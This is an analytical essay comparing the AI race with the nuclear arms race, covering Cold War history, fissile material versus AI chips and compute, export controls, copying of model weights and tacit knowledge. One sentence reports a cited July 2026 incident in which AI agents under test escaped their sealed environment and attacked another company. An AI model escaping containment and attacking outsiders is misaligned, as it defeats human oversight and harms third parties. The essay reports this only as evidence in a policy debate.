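# The AI race and the nuclear arms race: how hard each technology is to acquire, and whether disarmament is a model for AI

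## The two races and the two claims made about them

The nuclear arms race was the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union, from 1945 to the end of the Cold War, to build more and better nuclear weapons. The AI race is the current competition among companies and states, chiefly in the United States and China, to build more capable artificial intelligence. Officials, company heads and columnists often compare the two races, and two claims recur. One is that falling behind in AI is more dangerous than falling behind in nuclear weapons was, because AI know-how spreads more easily. The other is that nuclear disarmament is a model of restraint that restrictions on AI cannot match.

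### The nuclear race

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. When a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, the nucleus gives off energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. With enough fissile material in one place, this chain reaction grows so rapidly that the mass explodes. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and getting it is the hard part of building one. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs, so a state has to concentrate that isotope in a large plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors and has to be separated from the spent fuel in another kind of plant.

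The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, took both routes. Its scientists tested a plutonium device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and in August American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it and, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested its own bomb in August 1949.

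Both countries then developed thermonuclear weapons, in which a fission bomb sets off the fusion of hydrogen. The first full American test, in November 1952, had roughly 700 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. Britain, France and China had tested bombs by 1964, and the world's stockpile grew to a peak of about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

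The United States and the Soviet Union turned to treaties in earnest after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. By early 1963, according to Daley (2026) in *Proving the Negative*, their only remaining disagreement over a ban on all nuclear tests was how many inspections a year the Soviet Union would allow on its soil. They never settled it, and the treaty they signed that August still allowed underground tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, with nuclear states offering civilian technology and the others promising not to seek weapons. Kennedy had warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade, and *IAEA Solution* (2022), an article on bargains in technology races, partly credits the treaty with preventing it. The superpowers had their own motive for limiting that number. The political scientist Graham Allison (2024) writes in *National Insecurity of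 AI* that each would have liked a monopoly but preferred two nuclear powers to several.

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to cap their nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest, in 1972, and later agreed to cut them. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to eliminate nuclear weapons; Reagan's refusal to accept limits on his missile-defence programme helped to prevent a deal, according to The Korea Times' *Scrap nukes before our luck runs out* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

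### The AI race

In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson distinguishes two AI races. One is among about five American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and the other is between the United States and China, which has competing companies of its own. The two countries dominate because they hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, puts the American share at roughly 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent.

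All these companies build general models, which are programs that can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable models at a given date are called frontier models. A model is a very large mathematical function, and training sets the adjustable numbers inside it, called weights. The developer gives the model a passage of text, and the model predicts the next word. A standard procedure then works out what small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, makes all those changes, and moves on to the next passage. After trillions of words, the model predicts well enough to produce an essay or working code. Developers then train it further on practice tasks and on ratings of its answers.

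The arithmetic runs on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months. The computing power these chips supply is usually called compute. In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero treat compute as the counterpart of fissile material, a finite physical input that the product cannot be made without.

Running a finished model takes the same kind of chips as training it, but far fewer for any one user. The weights stay fixed, and the machine passes the user's words through them to produce an answer. At the end of training, the developer has a file containing these weights. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, fill two terabytes, about as much as an ordinary portable drive holds. Some developers guard the file and sell access to the model. Others publish it as an "open-weight" model, which anyone with enough chips can download and run.

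American and Chinese officials describe the goal of the AI race differently. American officials tend to define it as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive power and can improve itself, according to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations. Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government, Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 in testimony that Brookings published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Even so, a top Chinese official described AI in September 2026 as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*.

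### Whether it is an arms race

Chan's description of the Chinese aim relies on the economic concept of a general-purpose technology, which has uses across the whole economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the fields that adopt it. Electricity and the combustion engine are the standard examples. Axios' *Unlocking AI could upend geopolitics* (2018) reports the argument that AI is also a general-purpose technology and nuclear weapons are not. A warhead has one use, whereas Klyman and Piliero note that an AI system that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

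This is the main reason scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, found broad agreement on this in her literature review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Many of the works she read use "technology race" instead. She found the same scholars willing to call competition in military AI an arms race, because it involves actual weapons.

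Recent military developments support the comparison with the Cold War arms race. China showed drones that could fly alongside fighter jets at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, and Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme was behind. Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian report in *US, China race to build AI weapons* that the defence company Anduril began making similar aircraft in Ohio the following spring, three months ahead of schedule.

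*Killer Apps* (2019), an article by Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank CNAS, disputes that falling behind is the real danger for each country and argues that talk of an arms race itself creates new risks.

Hatz's larger question was what the nuclear comparison is good for. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that draws on the nuclear domain to derive lessons for AI, and followed up the reference lists. She left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendation about AI. That left 43. They fall into four problem areas:

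- the early development of a transformative technology, with the years 1938 to 1945 and the Baruch Plan as the usual cases;
- international security and strategy, including deterrence;
- international institutions and agreements, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, is a frequent model;
- domestic safety regulation, with lessons from nuclear power plants.

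Her central finding is that the comparison is useful even if AI and nuclear weapons are not closely similar. It supplies a vocabulary for strategic problems, shows what is unlikely to work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once proposed international ownership of atomic energy. This seems right, though her rules for selecting papers favoured it, because a scholar who thought the comparison worthless would seldom have written a paper that qualified. The finding also gives little support to the two claims about falling behind and disarmament, which depend on whether AI and nuclear weapons really differ in particular, measurable ways.

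### Who makes the comparison

In February 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams, reports that Donald Trump signed an executive order that November launching the Genesis Mission and likening its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The heads of AI laboratories make other nuclear comparisons. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, while Sam Altman of OpenAI often mentions the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI. Both examples come from a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval Politika published in Russian as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*.

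Some of this talk began as lobbying. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement as part of a longer campaign by technology executives.

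Gibbons, writing for War on the Rocks in September 2026, tests the comparison on three points, including command and safety. She grants that command is similar in that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and a company head can release a model that later harms millions. But voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas AI executives answer to investors. She finds safety very different for the two technologies, because states keep their warheads under guard while AI companies make their money by distributing models quickly and widely. She cites a July 2026 incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their sealed environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

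The third point is the Manhattan Project framing. Gibbons goes back to August 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard wrote, and Albert Einstein signed, a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium research could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be building them. Einstein later called signing it the biggest regret of his life. The forum essay *Are you really in a race?* adds that Germany decided against a Manhattan Project of its own in 1942, so the American scientists were for some years racing a rival who had dropped out. The parallel with China is loose, since Chinese companies are openly building advanced models, but this history still weakens the case for treating the Manhattan Project as a simple story of a race well won. Gibbons wants the US government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which a crash programme would not give it.

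### The claim about falling behind

Set out with the steps it needs, the claim that falling behind in AI is the greater danger runs like this:

1. Nuclear weapons require fissile material, which few states could make and which its holders could keep from others.
2. AI know-how, including methods and weights, passes between developers more easily than the means to build a bomb did.
3. A state that falls behind in AI may never recover, because better AI helps to build the next AI. A state that fell behind in nuclear weapons could build more, or could deter an attack with fewer.
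4. So falling behind in AI is more dangerous than falling behind in nuclear weapons was.

The columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) argues in *The AI danger that matters most?* that the AI race is as consequential as the nuclear race was, "but the danger of falling behind is far more severe". If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, he argues, the United States could have caught up by speeding up production. He thinks it could not catch up this way in AI, because each generation of models is used to build the next. He takes this point from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which sells AI-driven weapons and so stands to gain if people accept the argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar claim in September 2026, saying "Nothing would matter if China pulled away on AI" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

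None of them states the whole argument. Thiessen's case rests on the third step, self-improvement, and doesn't use the second. The two steps are in tension, since a country that can easily copy its rival's know-how should find it easier to catch up.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to joining the two claims in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects China to be able to steal American algorithms or model weights and use the stolen model as an automated researcher. If China took fewer precautions, it might reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, before the United States did. He also thinks that a country months behind at that stage could stay behind for good. On this reading, the leader loses its lead because AI is easy to copy, and self-improvement then keeps it from catching up. The argument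 is consistent only if the copying happens early and then stops mattering.

### The claim about disarmament

The other claim is usually a reply to people who want to repeat what they see as a nuclear success. Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, has called for an international AI treaty with inspections modelled on the US–Soviet agreements, according to a column in Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026). In The Nation's *Freeze AI!* Garrison Lovely takes his model from the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which brought an estimated one million people to a march to Central Park and asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Critics answer with some version of the following:

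1. States have cut their nuclear arsenals, and a few have given them up, in ways that others could check.
2. They could do this because nuclear weapons depend on fissile material and on large objects, which inspectors can find, count and watch someone destroy.
3. AI offers nothing comparable to remove. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them, nobody can recall a published model, and the same chips and models serve peaceful and military ends.
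4. Rivals therefore could not check a limit on AI, and would not accept a limit they could not check.
5. So nuclear disarmament offers a model of restraint that AI restriction cannot match.

In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former planner of American nuclear operations states the third step as "AI has no plutonium." But he does not draw the conclusion, and instead recommends export controls on chips and treaties based on compute thresholds and other things that outsiders can observe. Klyman and Piliero make the fullest case for the second and third steps, and they too think governments can control compute. Aschenbrenner argues for the fourth step, that any arms control agreement near superintelligence would be unstable because each side would be too tempted to break out of it and too afraid that the other would do so first.

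Again, no single source makes the whole argument, and hardly any of these writers discusses disarmament in the strict sense, which means reducing a class of weapons to zero or taking agreed steps towards that. Klyman and Piliero mostly discuss non-proliferation, which means keeping a weapon from those who do not yet have it. Aschenbrenner discusses arms control, which means agreed limits that leave both sides armed. Even the freeze would have left every existing warhead in place. Evidence that one of these approaches worked or failed may have little bearing on the others.

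Some critics accept the conclusion but reject the first step. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that American security guarantees did more than the treaty to hold the number down. Critics also dispute the fourth step. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control"), a German article of April 2026, concedes that algorithms are hard to verify but denies that nuclear weapons are easy to verify because they are physical objects. It argues that American and Russian inspectors saw only the parts of each other's arsenals that the two governments had agreed to show after decades of negotiation, and that other nuclear states allow no such inspections.

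## The materials and machines each technology needs

Both claims start from a contrast between the bomb, which needs fissile material that a few states can keep from everyone else, and AI, which supposedly needs nothing of the kind. Economists call a good excludable if its owner can stop other people from using it, as with a car but not a published recipe. An input is excludable if a builder must have it, cannot replace it, and can get it only from people who are able to refuse. An input can fail this test because a substitute exists or because too many people sell it. It can also pass for some years and then fail, since a buyer who is refused may smuggle it or learn to make it.

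### Why fissile material is the hard part

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, divides building a nuclear weapon into three stages: producing the nuclear material, turning it into a weapon, and fitting the weapon to an aircraft or missile. It ranks the first as the most difficult.

Uranium exists in almost all soil, water and rock, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). But only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to use the tiny difference in their mass to separate them. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, by the physicist John Holdren (2026), explains how gas centrifuges do this. Operators turn the uranium into a gaseous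 compound and feed it into a cylinder whose rotor spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The slightly heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the gas near the axis, now a little richer in uranium-235, passes to the next machine. Each machine enriches the gas so little that a plant chains together hundreds or thousands of them.

Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. By Holdren's figures, a kilogram of reactor fuel at 5 per cent uranium-235 takes about 7 units, and a kilogram at 93 per cent, the level weapon designers prefer, takes 202. Most of the work comes early, while there is still a lot of uranium-238 to remove, so a state that starts from reactor fuel has already done 71 per cent of the work needed to reach 93 per cent. This is why governments worry about civilian enrichment plants. The centrifuges that supply one large power reactor could instead enrich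 enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year.

The plutonium route needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls this separation easier than enrichment, because plutonium and uranium are different elements and can be separated chemically. But the spent fuel is so radioactive that the plant needs heavy shielding and remote handling. Holdren rates reprocessing as more demanding and dangerous than enrichment, and harder to conceal.

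Weapon design is a smaller obstacle. The basic principles have been public for decades, and the Office of Technology Assessment judged that a dedicated research programme could work out the engineering details. It also thought a competent designer could be confident, without a nuclear test, that a simple fission bomb would work. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) found that about 80 per cent of the project's money went on the plants that produced fissile material, and only 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. In his view, Germany was never close to a bomb because it never came near industrial production, even though its physicists understood much of the science.

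States that have these plants try to keep others from getting them. After India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, several industrial countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to limit sales of reactors, reprocessing equipment and enrichment machinery. The Office of Technology Assessment found that by 1993 a suspect state could hardly buy a complete plant, but could still get older technology and build its own equipment from parts with civilian uses. Iraq did this for electromagnetic enrichment. Pakistan illicitly passed enrichment technology to North Korea and Iran. Iran had an estimated 20,000 to 22,000 centrifuges before American aircraft struck its enrichment sites in June 2025. Fissile material is therefore imperfectly excludable, since refusals have made determined states spend years of work and a great deal of money but have not stopped all of them.

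### Who controls the chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists AI's inputs as data, algorithms and computing power, along with the skilled people who put them to use. Data and algorithms are information, and once they are published, their owners can seldom withhold them for long. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects. Whoever has a chip can unplug it, and while it runs one person's calculation it cannot run another's.

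Making an advanced AI chip takes several specialised companies, and one company dominates each step. A design company works out the circuits, and a fabrication plant builds them on silicon using lithography machines, which print patterns with light. The finest patterns usually require extreme ultraviolet light. According to figures collected by Sastry and colleagues, the American company Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre AI chip design. Taiwan's TSMC fabricated the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which had taken decades and billions of dollars to develop. These figures date from 2024 or earlier, and Nvidia's share in particular may have changed as its large customers design their own chips.

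The supply of extreme ultraviolet machines for chipmaking is more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Sastry and colleagues report between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. A government that wanted to cut off a would-be nuclear state had to persuade many exporters, whereas the Dutch government can act alone to cut off a would-be chipmaker's supply of these machines.

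The finished chips go into data centres. A few large cloud companies own much of this capacity, which they use themselves or rent out. Training a frontier model takes a very large site, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023. Electricity is the part of the chain that outsiders control least. Utilities and permitting authorities decide how quickly a company can connect a new site, but a large country can build power stations without a foreign supplier's consent. China already generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

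### One bomb's worth of uranium and one training run

The IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which inspectors cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating it as the minimum for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium, and if the IAEA adopted that figure, its inspectors would have to make about twice as many visits.

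At 93 per cent enrichment, about 27 kilograms of uranium contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Producing that much enriched uranium takes about 5,400 units of separative work, based on Holdren's figure of 202 units per kilogram. A modern commercial centrifuge does 50 units a year, so 109 machines could finish the work in a year, and about 400 could finish it in 100 days.

For the AI side, take a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations that also lasts 100 days. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. The number of chips follows in four steps:

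- Each chip does 0.4 × 10¹⁵, or 4 × 10¹⁴, useful operations a second.
- The run therefore takes 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.25 × 10¹² seconds of work by a single chip.
- One hundred days contain 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds.
- Finishing in that time takes 1.25 × 10¹² ÷ 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 145,000 chips.

If each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, the site draws roughly 200 megawatts. These round figures are illustrative and do not describe a particular model.

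| | Enriching one significant quantity | Training one large model |
|---|---|---|
| Total work | about 5,400 separative work units | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Machines, for 100 days | about 400 modern centrifuges | about 145,000 chips |
| Average power | 0.2–0.3 megawatts | about 200 megawatts |
| Electricity used | 0.5–0.8 million kilowatt-hours | about 480 million kilowatt-hours |

The training run uses roughly 600 to 900 times as much electricity as enriching the uranium. Fissile material is hard to get mainly because few companies can make modern centrifuges and their governments tightly restrict sales. Four hundred of these machines would fit inside one industrial building. Iran's oldest centrifuges do at most one unit of enrichment work a year, and at that rate it would take about 20,000 of them to enrich the same uranium in 100 days. For AI, the main obstacle is scale. Nvidia sells its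 chips commercially, but a frontier developer needs an enormous number of them in one place and as much electricity as a small city.

A small leak also matters more for uranium than for chips. Twenty-seven kilograms of stolen highly enriched uranium could be enough for a bomb, whereas 1,000 smuggled chips would be less than one per cent of what this training run needs.

The gap in cost is also large. The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945, which Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* converts to $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars and Wellerstein to about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 alone at $720–740 billion. About 75 per cent of that, or roughly $540 billion, goes on AI, according to an estimate by the research firm CreditSights cited by the technology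 news site Silicon Canals. This AI spending is 18 times Wellerstein's figure, or perhaps 12 or 13 times after adjusting for inflation since 2012.

This comparison overstates the cost of acquiring AI, because the companies' spending also buys capacity to serve hundreds of millions of customers. The cost of a single site is closer to what a follower would have to pay. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a construction cost of about $50 billion per gigawatt, so the 200-megawatt site would cost about $10 billion, and its owner could reuse it for the next model. Many governments and a fair number of companies could raise $10 billion once, but keeping pace every year is much harder, even for the leaders. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, says that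 Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, measured by free cash flow.

### Whether chips are AI's fissile material

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold the way they can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear control system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without them. They concede that computing power is the closest equivalent in AI and that a handful of firms dominate its supply. But smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips into China despite export controls, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also get more out of each chip. If very large training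 runs stop delivering improvements, access to the best chips may no longer be the bottleneck.

Part of this contrast rests on a mistake about nuclear materials. Uranium ore is widespread and plutonium barely exists in nature, yet Horowitz and Kahn call plutonium and enriched uranium "specialized minerals" and say that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. The ability to process these materials is scarce, as is the ability to make advanced chips from plentiful silicon. The lead in chipmaking is temporary, but nuclear advantages have eroded too. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and the suppliers' hold on enrichment technology has weakened ever since. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite estimates that the chokepoints in the chip supply chain have a half-life of five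 to ten years, which is substantial compared with that nuclear history.

Sastry and colleagues take the other side, arguing that chips are excludable, easy to count, concentrated in supply and, when thousands of them sit in one data centre, easy to detect. In their comparison with uranium, a mine produces ore, a mill concentrates it into yellowcake, and an enrichment plant turns that into reactor fuel or bomb material. Similarly, a fabrication plant produces chips, and a data centre uses them to produce models of varying capability. Strictly, a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium.

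They also list ways the comparison fails. Chips give off no radiation, so border guards cannot find them with radiation detectors, and inspectors cannot use measuring techniques that rely on radiation. Enriched uranium has few uses, so its owner's intentions are easier to guess than those of someone with a capable model, which has thousands of uses.

Horowitz and Kahn's most serious reservation is that someone who obtains a model's weights doesn't need to repeat the training run, which is the step that chip controls make difficult. Someone who obtains a bomb design still needs fissile material, and the lack of it has usually been enough to stop them. This difference supports Horowitz and Kahn's conclusion much better than the arguments to which they give the most space.

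### What export controls have stopped

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smuggling still occurs. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they misled Dell and Supermicro about the final destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Dodge and Hochberg, who want stricter controls, cite the case as proof that chips get past the existing ones. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of their article containing these examples, so the news reports and court filings are better evidence than their summary.

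Chinese companies can also use restricted chips through cloud services, without importing them. The same article cites a Reuters review of more than fifty public tender documents, which found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking this kind of access to restricted American chips. In late 2026, American rules barred the direct sale and shipment of the most advanced chips to Chinese firms but did not prevent those firms from using the chips remotely, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, an Italian report on technology companies' results.

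Renting chips through the cloud differs from smuggling them because the provider keeps the chips and can cut the customer off. That control is much less useful once a training run has finished, because the customer can download the trained model as a file. A bomb-maker using a centrifuge in a foreign plant, by contrast, would gain little unless the enriched uranium was shipped home.

The US government has also chosen to allow some chip sales to China. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip that the rules had until then kept out of China, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. This is consistent with chips being excludable, since a government can hardly sell permission for something it can't withhold. But it shows a pressure that nuclear suppliers rarely face, because weapons-grade uranium has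 almost no commercial market. Every chip that the United States withholds from China loses an American company a sale and gives a Chinese company a reason to make a substitute.

Chinese production is likely to matter more than smuggling in the long run. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. That would barely have been enough for one training run of the size in the worked example, and Huawei's chips were slower than Nvidia's best. Huawei has had more than a year since then to increase its output. Sastry and colleagues note an argument that manufacturers could make high-end chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, though considerably less efficiently. ASML's monopoly on those machines may therefore delay a Chinese supply more than it prevents one.

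On balance, the controls appear to have limited China's computing power without cutting it off. China's much smaller share of the world's AI computing capacity is consistent with this but does not prove it, because American companies have also outspent everyone else and would probably be ahead without the controls.

### Building, matching and running a model

Much of the disagreement about how hard AI is to acquire comes from treating access as a single threshold, when a follower may have any of three different goals.

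Building a new frontier model demands the most. It takes about as many chips as the 145,000 in the worked example, working together in one large site or a few closely linked ones, and the requirement rises as the leaders scale up. A smuggling ring that moves a few thousand chips a year makes little difference. Sastry and colleagues' argument is strongest at this level, because builders need huge numbers of chips that few companies can make.

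A company that only wants to match last year's best model needs less computing power. If better methods cut the computing power required to a third within a year, the same model would take about 48,000 chips for 100 days, or 16,000 for most of a year. That is within reach of a company that combines legal purchases, rented capacity and domestic chips. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model of January 2025 could compete with leading American systems on many tasks. Dodge and Hochberg repeat the report that training it cost less than $6 million, and add that DeepSeek almost certainly trained it on the outputs of Western models. If they are right about the outputs, the low figure shows how cheaply a company can follow a leader, but it is little evidence of what it would cost to build such a model first.

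Running a copied model takes far less hardware still. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 15 of them can hold the two-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model. In practice, an operator would use two standard servers with eight chips each. Those 16 chips are about one nine-thousandth of the number in the training run. They could not serve a large number of users, but they would be enough for a small team, a criminal group or a military unit. No export control could reliably keep 16 chips from a government, or from anyone else with a few hundred thousand dollars and a dealer willing to sell.

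Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of these lower thresholds. A state that copied a 1945 bomb design would still have to produce kilograms of fissile material for each bomb. In AI, the scarcity of computing power limits who can build frontier models, but it limits who can reproduce older models or copy existing ones much less or hardly at all. Sastry and colleagues largely accept this. They expect capabilities that only a few well-equipped developers have at first to spread over time to others with less computing power, and they suggest that controls on chips may mostly affect when that happens and who gets the capabilities first.

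## How the know-how spreads

Chips limit who can train a frontier model, but the claim about falling behind depends on know-how, which supposedly spreads more easily between AI developers than the means to build a bomb did. People use "know-how" to mean three things. The first is written knowledge, which papers, manuals and blueprints can convey. The second is tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by doing and by working with experts, which documents can't fully convey. The third is the makers' skill embodied in a product, which the product's owner benefits from without learning it.

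Nuclear know-how exists in writing and as tacit skill, but not in a product that can be copied. A thief who steals a warhead still cannot make another. The simulation programs that weapons laboratories use come closest, since they contain decades of work and can be copied. But they only predict how a bomb would behave, and someone still has to build it. An AI model's weights are a file that is also the working product. The file captures the skill that went into choosing the data and steering the training run, and every copy can do what the original does.

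### Copying a trillion weights

Operators often store each weight in one byte instead of two, which halves the file size with little loss of quality. A model with a trillion weights then fills one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A one-gigabit internet line, which an ordinary office can rent, carries 10⁹ bits a second, so the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about two hours and 13 minutes. If overhead uses a tenth of the line's capacity, the transfer still takes less than two and a half hours.

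The recipient then needs hardware to run the model and a program that passes words through the weights. This smaller file fits on one server with eight H200 chips, half of what the two-byte version needs. Free programs exist for published models, but someone who stole an unpublished model would also have to steal the developer's code or work out how the model is put together.

One server can run the model for a small organisation. Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which a stolen model works as an automated researcher, would require a great many servers, so a shortage of chips would still limit what a thief could do with the file. The file also doesn't include the training data or methods. Whoever has it can adapt the model and remove its safeguards, but learns little about how to build a better one.

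### What spies gave the Soviet Union

Of the early followers, the Soviet Union had the best written knowledge of how to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was close to a copy. Carl Robichaud, a longtime funder of nuclear security work, writes in the magazine Asterisk that a 1949 American intelligence report put the most likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at 1950. The Soviet test came within months of that report.

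Even so, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and its crash programme took longer than the Manhattan Project had. The historian David Holloway has estimated that espionage saved the programme a year or two. But stolen documents could not supply uranium, which the Soviet Union was short of, or a reactor to turn it into plutonium. The Soviet Union had a nearly complete description of the bomb and still spent years making the material for it.

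### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, secretly began testing how close a newcomer could get to building a bomb using only written knowledge. Analysts called whichever state might get the bomb next the "Nth country." The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the declassified records.

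Livermore gave the task to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon that would significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations. They could use only published sources, along with unclassified computing and technical help. The committee overseeing them communicated only in writing, because a facial expression might have revealed that the physicists were on the right track.

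They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it sets off a chain reaction. They could have finished a uranium bomb of the Hiroshima type much sooner, but they thought implosion had more potential and was a more interesting problem. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a final design. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, later told them the bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

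This is good evidence that the design of a simple fission bomb was no longer a secret by the mid-1960s, but nobody built the device. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote a critique, but censors have since blacked out so much of it that its objections remain unclear, according to the Nuclear Museum. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have managed it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American PhDs in their subject. The three saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing.

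The report also estimated that an Nth country would have to spend about $60 million to build a reactor and the plants to process its uranium and plutonium, and $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff. Three person-years of design work cost almost nothing by comparison.

### Tacit knowledge and uninvention

Many people after the war believed that the bomb had a secret that could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper. When Frank introduced the briefings on the experiment, he granted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but he thought most technical people would say that understanding was much harder to transfer.

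Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed this idea in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The weapons designers they interviewed said their work depended on judgement that newcomers acquired over years alongside experienced colleagues. Equations and computer programs could not settle every question, and a designer had to know when to distrust them. The paper also examines later weapons programmes, which were generally slow even though their scientists knew that a bomb was possible. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos but still took from 1947 to 1952 to build its own bomb.

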